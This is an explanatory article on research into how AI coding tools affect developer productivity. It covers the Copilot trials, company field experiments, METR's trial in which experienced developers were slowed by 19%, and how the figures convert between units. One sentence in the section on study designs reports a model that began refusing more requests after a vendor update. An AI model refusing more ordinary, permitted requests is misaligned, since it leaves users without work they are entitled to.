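# How AI Coding Tools Affect Developer Productivity, and Why the Evidence Goes Out of Date

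## How developer productivity with AI is measured

AI coding tools use large language models to write, edit and check software. GitHub Copilot, released in June 2022, was the first to be widely used. Economists, software-engineering researchers and the companies that sell the tools have since tried to measure their effect on developer productivity, and they disagree even on whether it is positive. Sida Peng and colleagues reported in 2023 that programmers with Copilot finished a set exercise in 55.8% less time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when using early-2025 tools. Cui and colleagues, who ran experiments inside companies, found that developers with AI tools completed roughly 26% more tasks.

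Some of the disagreement between studies reflects real differences in how the tools affected productivity, because the tools improved quickly and a short exercise has little in common with a change to a ten-year-old codebase. But researchers also measured productivity at different points in a developer's work and reported it in different units.

### From a line of code to a release

When a developer has to fix an export button that fails on large files, her team has probably described the fault in an issue, an entry in a tracking system such as Jira. She works in a separate copy of the codebase, edits lines of code in several files, and saves her edits as commits, each a group of related edits with a short description. When the fix works, she opens a pull request, which asks the team to add her change to the main code. A colleague reviews it, may send it back for revision, and then merges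 it. Some weeks later, the team packages the merged changes into a release, a numbered version that users can install.

Suppose a developer fixes a broken button by changing 120 lines of code in one pull request. If an AI tool makes the same repair and adds 300 lines of automated tests, her output in lines of code is 3.5 times as high, but her pull-request count is still one and the customer has the same working button. The extra tests may well be worth having, but a researcher can't tell that from the line count.

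Researchers measure productivity at different stages, from writing code to its use after release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, count lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases, and also look at app store downloads and ratings. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, follow work inside companies and add two late-stage measures: resolved Jira issues (which in their data means the code has gone live) and resolved "epics", which are whole features or projects. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, count pull requests merged within 28 days of creation, so that those from the last weeks of the study have the same chance of counting as earlier ones. They acknowledge that this measure favors developers who make many small changes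 and can miss drawbacks such as more complicated code.

Measures from late in the development process, such as releases, are more meaningful than early ones, such as commits, but harder to use. Most developers publish no release in a given week, and a percentage change can't be calculated from a starting level of zero. Demirer and colleagues therefore had to exclude developers who had no releases in the weeks before they adopted a tool. Their analysis of people who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers 17,346 developers for commits but only 2,800 for releases.

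### Four kinds of tool

Autocomplete, which spread from 2022, suggests the next lines of code as the developer types. Chat assistants followed with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. At first, developers copied code between the browser and their editor, until GitHub Copilot and the editor Cursor built chat into the editing window in September 2023.

Interactive agents spread from early 2025. A developer describes a task, and the agent edits several files, runs the code and tries again while the developer watches and approves. Autonomous agents arrived in May 2025 with OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's coding agent. They work on a task unattended in the cloud and return a finished pull request. Demirer and colleagues call these "sync" and "async" agents, but acknowledge that the line between them is blurring because developers can run Claude Code or Codex either way.

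Each kind of AI coding tool covers different stages of development. Autocomplete speeds up only the typing of lines. An interactive agent also handles changes across files and helps the developer prepare commits and pull requests, while an autonomous agent produces the pull requests itself. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, none of these tools releases the software. A large gain at the first stage therefore reaches users only after several stages of human work.

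The same tool can also run on different models. Anthropic released three versions of its Opus model (4, 4.1 and 4.5) between May and November 2025, so "Claude Code" in a dataset from that year covers all of them. GitHub's autonomous agent has no public version history.

### Study designs

In a laboratory trial, researchers give every participant the same task and randomly choose who may use AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if their finishing times differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the AI. But the trial lacks realism because the researchers invent the task, which leaves out the existing codebase, the reviewer, and the developer's knowledge of both.

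The newest version of this design has no group working without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This is a clean comparison of the two models, but it doesn't show how either compares with unaided work.

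Field experiments use random assignment in real work. A company can give a random share of its developers access to a tool and compare their output with that of the other developers over the following months. METR instead randomised individual tasks. Developers in its study listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

Studies that randomise by task and studies that randomise by person are both open to selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. When researchers randomise by task, developers can leave out tasks they would hate to do without AI. Randomising by person reduces this problem, but people who refuse to work without AI may not sign up, and METR notes that this design has less power to detect an effect.

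Other weaknesses affect AI trials in general. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run randomised trials of AI assistance in fields from biosecurity to software. Participants always know whether they have the AI, so their expectations affect their work. Members of the control group can secretly use a chatbot. It is also unclear what "without AI" should mean, because code editors were already completing words and function names before Copilot. The vendor may also change the model during the trial. One interviewee saw a model start refusing more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. If such a change affects both groups equally, the comparison is still valid, but the result describes a system that changed during the trial rather than a single model.

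Without random assignment, researchers compare how output changes at firms that adopt an AI tool and firms that don't. For example, if adopters go from 100 pull requests a week to 130 while the other firms go from 100 to 110 over the same months, a difference-in-differences estimate of the tool's effect is 30 minus 10, or 20 pull requests a week. Chen and Stratton use this method on 718 firms that adopted at different times. The estimate is right only if both groups would have grown by the same amount without the tool. If a firm buys AI licences because it is about to build a big product, the estimate wrongly includes the extra work on that product. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which plausibly has little to do with growth. That is reasonable, though nobody can verify it directly. They also count every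 engineer at an adopting firm as an adopter, including those who never open the tool, and they suspect that this lowers their estimates.

An event study follows individual developers week by week around the date they adopt a tool. People tend to try new tools when they are busy, which can bias the results, so Demirer and colleagues match each adopter with a developer who opened a pull request exactly one year before the adoption date. They use the earlier year because by 2025 an apparent non-adopter might well have been using AI privately. The comparison is more credible if the two groups followed similar trends in the weeks before adoption. The researchers also ran the same analysis on two coding tools unrelated to AI and found very small effects. Because the comparison group is from a year earlier, the method cannot account for other changes in software work between the two years.

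Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated what adopters of the new agents would have merged without them, based on the daily output of Microsoft engineers who never used the agents. This method, called synthetic control, accounts for holidays and company-wide trends but not for events that affected only adopters.

Surveys cost less than any of these methods and can cover things that repositories don't record, such as satisfaction or whether the extra work was worth doing. They can't establish how much time developers saved, because developers have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR has found such estimates quite unreliable when it could check them against measured times. The difference between the estimates and the measurements is called the perception gap.

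### Converting the figures

Most trials report a time change, the percentage by which AI lengthens or shortens a task. Companies and developers tend to use speed multiples, which are the time without AI divided by the time with it. The speed multiple equals 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the time change, written as a decimal that is negative when AI shortens the task.

| Reported figure | Time with AI, for a task that takes 60 minutes without | Speed multiple |
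|---|---|---|
| 55.8% less time | 26.5 minutes | 2.26x |
| "speedup" of −18% | 49.2 minutes | 1.22x |
| 19% more time | 71.4 minutes | 0.84x |

In the middle row, METR's "speedup of -18%" for one group in its later trial means that those developers took an estimated 18% less time, not that they slowed down. The "55.8% faster" in the first row means well over twice as fast, not 1.56 times as fast.

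Averages also depend on the unit. If one developer halves the time a task takes and another needs 50% longer, the mean time change is zero, but their speed multiples are 2x and 0.67x, with a mean of 1.33x. Averages can also mislead when developers start from different levels. Demirer and colleagues imagine one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. The average of their percentage gains is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%, from 101 commits to 112. (The paper gives the second figure as 5%, which comes from dividing the average gain in commits by the pair's combined output.) Demirer and colleagues report the average of individual percentage gains because they want the effect on the typical user, but a company that wants to know the change in its total output needs the combined figure.

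Cui and colleagues' 26% increase is in finished tasks per developer, while the figures in the table are time per task. A 26% increase in finished tasks would mean 21% less time per task only if developers spent all their hours on the tasks that researchers count, and if neither the hours nor the size of the tasks changed, but real working weeks don't meet these conditions.

METR (2026) gives a worked example in a May note on task substitution. An engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. If she still divides her time equally, she now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day, twice as many pull requests as before. Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. Her new day's work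 would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The value she produces rises by between 33% and 50%, or 41% on one simple assumption about how documents and pull requests combine.

The gap widens as the tools get better. If the time needed for a pull request falls from five hours to one, the same arithmetic gives a 67% gain on the old work, 124% in value and 200% on the new work. The gap widens partly because people take on jobs they would never have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in an afternoon may have saved a week of work, but the dashboard was worth far less than a week to her. METR (2026) therefore asked the 349 technical workers it surveyed between February and April 2026 how much more value they were creating, as distinct from how much faster they worked.

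The overall speedup also depends on the tasks done without AI. In an analysis of its own staff's Claude Code sessions, METR (2026) describes a researcher who spends half the day coding at 4x speed and half in meetings. In an eight-hour day, the four hours of coding produce what would have taken sixteen hours without AI, so the day holds twenty hours of work and the overall speedup is 2.5x. But if coding took up half the day *before* AI, the same 4x would cut eight hours of work to five, an overall speedup of only 1.6x. A claim of "4x on half my work" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether that half was measured before or after adopting AI.

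### Why nobody can simply average the results

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports to try to make this literature comparable. Of these, 27 were explicitly about productivity and 18 were about related matters such as satisfaction and well-being. The reviewers found 187 different "markers", their word for any measure, opinion question or interview theme that stood in for productivity. The median paper used five markers in each group, or six once the reviewers pooled them.

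Most papers do not share one solid measure that would let their results be averaged. Time is the most common category, but Wittig and colleagues found it reported as minutes, percentage changes, agreement scales and interview remarks, some for whole tasks and some for parts of tasks. Two studies of completion time can usually be compared only on whether it went up or down. The reviewers judged a meta-analysis, which pools effect sizes into one estimate, infeasible and recorded the direction of each result instead.

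By that count, 63% of 167 results on explicit productivity were positive, 10% were negative and most of the rest were neutral. Results based on developers' own perceptions were positive more often than objective ones, at 71% against 55%. Wittig and colleagues call their significance tests exploratory, since several results could come from the same paper, but the difference fits what METR found about self-estimates. Some questionnaires also make slowdowns hard to detect, because a developer who disagrees that "my productivity is improved" may have seen no change or may have slowed down.

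Agents have since made time harder to measure. Participants in METR's later trial started an agent on one task and worked on another while it ran, then struggled to report how long the first had taken. METR's November pilot counted only active human hours. For the session analysis, METR's researcher added up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. These rules give different speed multiples for a developer who leaves an agent running through lunch.

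A productivity figure needs to be reported with the models, the tool around them, the people, the tasks and the date. Paskov and colleagues make the same point about AI trials in general, which they say estimate the effect of a specific model, at one time, for a specific population and task. The 19% slowdown comes from 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The Microsoft estimate covers command-line agents in early 2026, among engineers who had had Copilot in their editors for years, so it measures what the agents added to existing AI help.

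Those circumstances change. One of Paskov's interviewees observed that the same people six months later are more used to working with AI and will perform differently. When a new model comes out, researchers can rerun an automated benchmark on it, but to repeat a trial they have to recruit a new group of people.

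## Trials of code-completion tools, 2022 to 2024

Researchers studied autocomplete tools first, collecting data for five substantial studies, most of them on GitHub Copilot, between May 2022 and January 2025. According to GitHub's *GPT-4o Copilot* (2025), in March 2025 the company retired the last of the Copilot completion models from those years, which was based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (July 2026) still cites the 2022 figure as evidence of Copilot's benefits.

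### Timed tasks

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest trial, which ran from 15 May to 20 June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's Codex model. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

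The freelancers had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server answers a browser's request for a web page, but this one only had to read a request as text and return the right reply as text, without handling any network traffic. Everyone started from the same skeleton and could see the twelve automated tests their code had to pass. Completion time ran from the moment a participant opened the assignment to the first commit that passed all twelve. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Both groups could search the web as usual.

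Thirty-five of the 45 people with Copilot finished, as did 35 of the 50 without it. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8%. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) is wide, from 21% to 89%, or about 1.3x to 9x as a speed multiple. The averages leave out the people who didn't finish. If Copilot helped some slower programmers finish, they would have raised the Copilot group's average time, so the true benefit may be somewhat larger than reported.

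Both groups also estimated the gain, and each averaged 35%. The control group had never used Copilot and had only watched a one-minute video about it, so the matching answers suggest that people reported what they expected rather than what they had experienced. Peng and colleagues conclude that participants underestimated the tool.

A task like this involves only one activity, writing new code to a complete specification. Like other laboratory tasks, it involved no large existing codebase and no reviewer. Participants did not have to find out what a customer wanted, and they knew they were finished when the tests passed. Copilot was trained on public code, which contains many simple web servers, so the task probably suited it better than work on a company's private codebase would have. Peng and colleagues did not examine code quality beyond the twelve tests, and they warned that the gains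 might differ for other tasks and languages.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, started from that exercise and designed a trial closer to ordinary work at Google, where they were employees. In June and July 2024 they recruited 96 of the company's software engineers, trained all of them on its AI tools, and then randomly assigned half to work with the tools switched off. The other half could use autocomplete, a "smart paste" that adapts copied code to its new surroundings, and a box for describing an edit in plain words. Google built all three features for internal use, and the researchers do not name the models behind them.

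The engineers had to turn an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines into a service that logs messages. They had to search and edit unfamiliar code, update build and test files, and get the tests to pass. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114, a 16% reduction. A test on the logarithms of the times, which compares them proportionally, gave p = 0.038, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

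The headline figure of 21% less time comes from a regression that also adjusts for the engineers' seniority, the hours they normally spend coding and how widely they already used AI. Its 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more. The adjustment leaves the estimate about the same size but makes it uncertain whether the tools helped. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty but still describe the features as making developers faster.

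Paradis and colleagues think their result differs from the freelancers' mainly because Google engineers are a more uniform group than programmers on Upwork. That may be right, but the task and the tools were different too, and comparing two trials can't separate these causes. The researchers expected the effect to change as tools and skills improved, and called it "a moving target".

### Everyday work

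Timed exercises can't show whether people get more done in a normal week. Three companies tested this by giving Copilot to a random share of their developers, who carried on with their usual work. The companies ran the experiments to decide whether to adopt the tool, and shared the data with Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), who analysed it in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. After exclusions, the data covered 4,867 developers: 1,521 at Microsoft, 316 at Accenture's offices in Southeast Asia and 3,030 at an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer.

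Microsoft invited about half of its participants by email in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised sign-ups to 42.5%, but the company opened Copilot to the control group that spring because those developers had heard of AI assistants and wanted one. Accenture started in late July 2023 and added a training session. About 60% of its invited group took up the tool before the control group got access in December. The manufacturer invited everyone, in random order, over about six weeks in September and October 2023, so its comparison lasted only until it invited the last teams.

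Many developers with access to Copilot never used it, and comparing users with non-users would reintroduce selection effects. Cui and colleagues therefore compared everyone in the invited group with everyone in the control group, whether or not they used Copilot, and scaled up the difference to account for non-use. Suppose 40% of an invited group use the tool, nobody in the control group does, and the invited group completes 10% more pull requests. If the invitation has no effect on people who ignore it, the whole gain must come from the 40%, so their output rose by about 25% (10 divided by 0.4). Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It measures the effect on people who use the tool because they got access, not the average effect of buying licences for everyone.

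The division also magnifies chance variation. If the first comparison is off by four percentage points, the estimate for users is off by ten. Cui and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more weight to weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

The paper measures completed tasks by the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. That number rose by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%.

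| Company | Developers | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% | 12.9 | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | +54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26.1% | 10.3 | +6% to +46% | 100% |

The combined figure weights each experiment by its precision (one divided by the square of its standard error). The manufacturer supplied most of the developers, but its experiment was so short that it received only 6% of the weight. Microsoft received nearly two thirds and is the only company whose own interval excludes zero. The effect is modest in absolute terms. Microsoft's developers completed about 0.87 pull requests a week before the experiment, so a 27% rise means roughly one extra pull request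 every four weeks.

The estimate also depends on choices that reasonable researchers could make differently. Without the weighting by take-up, the combined gain is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, which is compatible with no effect. The weighting is sensible because weeks in which both groups used Copilot equally can't show its effect. But the researchers registered the study only in October 2024, after the experiments had ended, so the public registration didn't commit them to a method in advance.

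Cui and colleagues also report an earlier Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned in 2023 after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, completed pull requests fell by an estimated 39%, with a standard error of 37 points. This estimate is shaky because Microsoft had not logged when the control group began using Copilot. Including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21.3%, and the confidence interval still just excludes zero. Comparing adopters with non-adopters, without using the random assignment, gives a gain of only 6.2%. Cui and colleagues consider that method less credible, but the result is at the lower edge of the confidence interval from their experiments, which is a reason not to treat the 26% as precise.

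The weighting also determines which version of Copilot the Microsoft result describes. It puts most emphasis on the weeks around March 2023, after the reminders had gone out. On 14 February, the day before the first reminder, GitHub (2023) announced a better model for Copilot. The Microsoft figure therefore mostly reflects the upgraded version, not the one the freelancers used in 2022. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* describes how the company later replaced Codex altogether. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that, if Copilot improved over time, the weighting affects what their estimate measures.

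The number of pull requests doesn't measure code quality. Cui and colleagues used the share of software builds that succeeded as a rough check. At Accenture, developers with Copilot built their code 92% more often, but their success rate fell by 17%. That could mean that they accepted suggestions and then used the build to find mistakes. At Microsoft the rate barely changed. GitHub's *Research* (2024), an account of a randomised trial at Accenture, reported better results, which DevClass (2024) quoted as 8.69% more pull requests and 84% more successful builds. The number of successful builds can rise while the success rate falls, because people build more often.

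Beginners plausibly benefited most from autocomplete, but the trials did not establish this. Cui and colleagues state in their abstract that less experienced developers saw greater productivity gains. At Microsoft, developers who had joined more recently than the median completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, against 13% for those who had been there longer. The increases were 40% for junior and 7% for senior job levels. But chance could easily produce differences of this size in data this noisy (p = 0.21 and p = 0.13). The difference in adoption was clearer, with 82% of newer staff eventually trying Copilot, against 72% of longer-serving staff. Peng and colleagues also found larger gains for less experienced freelancers, just short of statistical significance, while the Google estimates pointed weakly towards larger gains for senior engineers.

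In *Dear Diary* (2024), Butler, Suh and colleagues studied both beliefs and output in a three-week trial at Microsoft in the summer of 2023. The trial recruited engineers with little or no experience of Copilot. In the final sample, 35 people received Copilot and 29 worked without it, and 42 existing users were included for comparison. Participants filled in a short daily diary and let the researchers see logs of their code changes, pull requests and time spent in development tools.

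Among the new users, agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 on a five-point scale, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust in the tools did not change significantly. Developers liked Copilot for repetitive code, documentation and questions they would otherwise have typed into a search engine, but complained about suggestions that looked right but were wrong. One wrote that Copilot "slows me down and gets in the way".

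The logs showed no significant change in any measure of output, but this is only weak evidence that Copilot didn't work, because a three-week trial with 64 people in its two randomised groups would probably miss a gain of 26%. Cui and colleagues studied far more developers over many more weeks, and their confidence interval was still 40 points wide. Many participants also didn't follow the instructions. A quarter of the control group admitted trying AI tools, and a quarter of the treatment group never used Copilot. Butler and colleagues left non-compliant people out of their analysis of beliefs, which weakens the benefit of random assignment there.

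The diaries are more informative about why laboratory gains shrink at work. Participants reported days full of meetings, planning, on-call duty and email, with no code to complete. Butler and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers spent 21% of their time coding. If a tool cut that time by the 55.8% that the freelancers saved and changed nothing else, a week's work would take about 12% less time.

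### Code that the next developer inherits

A tool that helps one developer write code faster may slow down the next if the code is hard to understand. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, between October 2024 and January 2025. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of those solutions at random and extended it without AI.

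The study's best-known result comes from its first phase, in which the median completion time was 30.7% shorter for AI users. Borg and colleagues gave AI to people who already liked working with it instead of assigning it at random, partly so that participants would stick to the rules, and they describe the result as observational. Nearly half of all participants also took breaks, so the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with people's own estimates of how long they had worked. The AI group contained somewhat more Java beginners. After adjusting for Java skill and AI habits, the researchers still estimated a large gain, about 56% less time for habitual AI users, but this adjustment can't rule out other differences between people who seek out AI and people who don't.

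This trial no longer tested only autocomplete. Of the 39 solutions written with AI, 21 involved GitHub Copilot, 13 ChatGPT, 9 Cursor, 5 JetBrains AI and 4 Claude, with several people using more than one. Participants reported which products they used, but not which models. Nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, but some came close to supervising the AI instead of writing code themselves. One Cursor user "felt more like a product manager than a programmer". As a result, the amount of code added varied widely. The median AI user added 123 lines and the median non-user 166, but four AI users added more than 2,000 each, including one who added 10,788. Nobody working without AI added more than 660.

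In the randomised second phase, 40 developers extended AI-assisted code and 35 extended code that people had written without AI. The median times were 136 and 173 minutes, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.56). Code quality scores were almost identical, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10, and median test coverage, the share of the code that automated tests run, was 70% in both groups. Borg and colleagues had wanted 128 people for this phase and got 75, enough to detect only large differences. The trial is therefore some evidence that AI-assisted code isn't dramatically harder to work with, at least for one change to a small application. It didn't cover codebases that have absorbed thousands of such changes over several years, or agents that write far more code than a person would.

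### What the trials justified by the end of 2024

Borg and colleagues' results were not yet public at that point, but the other four studies were. InfoQ's *Study Shows AI Coding Assistant Improves Developer Productivity* (September 2024) had brought the 26% figure to a wide audience of developers. Mert Demirer, who worked on both the study behind that figure and the freelancer trial, told MIT Sloan that "productivity effects are real", but that nobody knew what they would look like in five or ten years.

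Autocomplete saved time on well-specified coding tasks, very likely a lot on small new programs and less on changes to a large company's code. Inside companies it probably raised the number of pull requests, though the increase could have been anywhere from small to substantial. Smaller trials disagreed. Borg and colleagues describe one at ANZ Bank in which about 100 developers finished Python exercises 42% faster with Copilot, while Cui and colleagues cite a 2022 trial that found no significant difference in completion time. Very few results pointed to a slowdown, and those were too noisy to be good evidence of one. It was reasonable for a manager to buy licences on this evidence, but not to plan for teams to work twice as fast.

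The trials left much of software development untested. Nobody had run a randomised trial of agents that edit files and run code on their own, and few randomised comparisons had included the newest chat tools. The company experiments measured work only up to the pull request, so they could not show whether users received more working software. They also lasted months at most, and many participants were new to the tools, so they did not establish how much developers gain with practice or how much damage builds up from code that nobody fully understands.

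By the end of 2024, no large randomised trial had timed experienced developers, with and without AI, on real tasks in a mature codebase they knew well. This was the most important gap in the evidence. Peng and colleagues timed freelancers on a new toy program, and Paradis and colleagues timed Google engineers on code they had never seen. Cui and colleagues and Butler and colleagues observed developers in their own codebases, but they counted output and did not time individual tasks.

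## The early-2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial that filled this gap, though with only sixteen developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed them on 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for years. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, but the developers thought it had saved them a fifth of their time.

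Becker and colleagues at METR measured how long developers took to complete real tasks, and defined each task before anyone knew whether AI would be available for it. They wanted to avoid the artificial exercises of earlier laboratory trials and the pull-request counts of earlier field experiments. A developer with AI may split one change into several pull requests, raising the count without getting more done.

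### How the trial worked

METR looked for regular contributors to popular open-source projects through its own contacts, Reddit forums and GitHub profiles. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, and METR narrowed the list to about twenty who had long records of contributing to their projects. Several left early. METR also excluded the work of three developers, two because their projects had paused and one who had cheated extensively.

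The sixteen developers in the results had averaged five years and 1,500 commits on their projects. These included the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Hugging Face's Transformers and the main Haskell compiler. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, though sizes ranged from tens of thousands of lines to eight million.

Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work they wanted to do anyway. METR asked them to split anything longer than two hours where they could. The developers estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on the task (METR used a different random method for 25 early tasks). In one task, a function in the stdlib library split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into a sentence for every exclamation mark. The developer expected the fix to take an hour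 without AI or 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned to the group without AI and took 24 minutes.

When a task allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Otherwise they had to avoid all generative AI, including autocomplete such as Copilot, but could still use search engines. They worked through their tasks in any order, usually recording their screens, and submitted each change for the project's normal review. They reported how many minutes they had actively worked on each task before and after the review. METR paid them $150 an hour. It had considered bonuses for finished tasks but feared that these would encourage people to cut corners or split up their work.

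METR also gave the developers subscriptions to Cursor Pro and trained them on a 30-minute call. Cursor is a code editor with AI autocomplete, a chat window and an agent mode that edits files and runs commands, so the trial covered interactive agents as well as older kinds of tool. Developers used the agent on 55% of the tasks that allowed AI and the chat on 48%. In the recordings that METR analysed in detail, the most common models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34% of tasks, plus 25% in its slower "thinking" mode) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (23%). According to Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, no participant had adopted Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, because they were so new. The trial ran from February to June 2025, but developers finished most of the tasks in February and March.

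### From task times to 19%

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks that allowed AI took 34% longer on average, but this overstates the slowdown because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that, without AI, those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes and the other group's 106, a difference of about 9%. Chance can easily produce a difference this large (p = 0.28), but adjusting for it reduces the estimated slowdown from 34% to about 22%.

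Becker and colleagues made the correction task by task, with a regression:

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable "AI" is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI on a task and 0 if not. The coefficient β is the effect of AI on the logarithm of the time, after adjusting for how long the developer expected the task to take. Using logarithms compares times proportionally, so a ten-hour task doesn't outweigh dozens of short ones. The researchers converted β to a proportional change in time by calculating e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.174 means a 19% increase.

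Suppose a developer forecasts an hour for each of two bug fixes. The one without AI takes 66 minutes, 10% over the forecast, and the one with AI takes 78 minutes, 30% over. AI has then added 18% to the time (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18). The regression pools many such comparisons and also estimates how closely the forecasts track real times (the δ in the formula). Developers often underestimate how long tasks will take, but they made these forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI, so their optimism affects both groups of tasks alike.

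METR's interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the data are consistent with an hour-long job taking 61 to 83 minutes with AI. The effect could be close to zero, but AI is very unlikely to have saved these developers much time.

Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis in several other ways:

| Version of the analysis | Extra time with AI |
|---|---|
| Main regression | 19% |
| Simple ratio of average times | 34% |
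| Without the 25 early tasks | 20% |
| Only developers who finished every task they had committed to | 21% |
| Only developers who finished every such task in the group without AI | 42% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Tasks with recordings, using the developers' reported times | 24% |
| The same tasks, using the length of the recording | 25% |
| Extreme assumptions about tasks that nobody had yet reviewed | 14% to 23% |

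Developers knew whether they had used AI when they reported their times, which could have biased the reports, but the reported times closely matched the recordings. Figures from the smaller subsets are noisy, as the 42% shows, but every version of the analysis points to a slowdown. All versions use the same sixteen developers, so they can't show whether others would have slowed down too.

### The perception gap

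METR also collected predictions from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists. It described the trial to them in detail and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate guess, and about a third up to $100.

| Estimate | Effect on task time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
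| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 minutes |

The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers'. The developers' estimates of AI's effect on their speed hardly changed after they did the work, although on average they had spent many hours using AI and had timed themselves throughout.

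The "before" and "after" figures come from different questions. Developers forecast the effect of AI on each task, but afterwards they gave a single number for the whole study, such as 2 if AI had made them twice as fast or 0.5 if it had made them half as fast. METR weighted these answers by how many tasks each person had completed. The 20% figure therefore reflects general impressions formed over weeks of work, which may be less accurate than judgments of a single task just finished.

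Developers were better at judging which tasks were long and which were short. Their forecasts had a correlation with actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 would be a perfect match. They could also tell to some extent where AI would help, though they greatly overestimated how much. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell.

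METR (2025) considers the perception gap a more robust finding than the slowdown. The upper end of the range for AI's benefit is close to zero, while developers' two estimates were both savings of 20% or more, so the gap would remain even if AI had no effect. METR also expected the gap to appear in more settings than the 19% slowdown. It considered leading its announcement with the gap but decided that this would play down a slowdown it had measured.

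Developers do not always overrate the tools. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial underestimated how much time Copilot saved, and those who had used it guessed the same saving as those who had not. In both trials, using the tool made little difference to what people believed. This is a reason to distrust self-estimates in general, but their errors vary in size and direction, so subtracting 39 points from a survey result would not correct it.

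Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, suggests that AI-assisted coding feels faster because it takes less mental effort and leaves time for other small jobs. Some evidence fits this, since screen recordings show more idle time when developers had AI, and 69% of developers kept using Cursor after the study. But while some developers told METR that AI made the work easier, another noticed no difference, and Becker and colleagues could not determine whether trading speed for ease helped explain the results.

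### Why the tools may have cost time

The slowdown is surprising because nobody had to use AI. A developer who noticed that Cursor was wasting time could have closed it and worked as usual, and the measured effect would then have been near zero. Becker and colleagues think developers kept using the tools partly because they mistakenly believed the tools were saving them time.

The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They concluded that five probably contributed and six probably didn't, while the evidence on the other ten was unclear. They warn that the trial was too small to test subgroups reliably, so the evidence for any single cause is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself.

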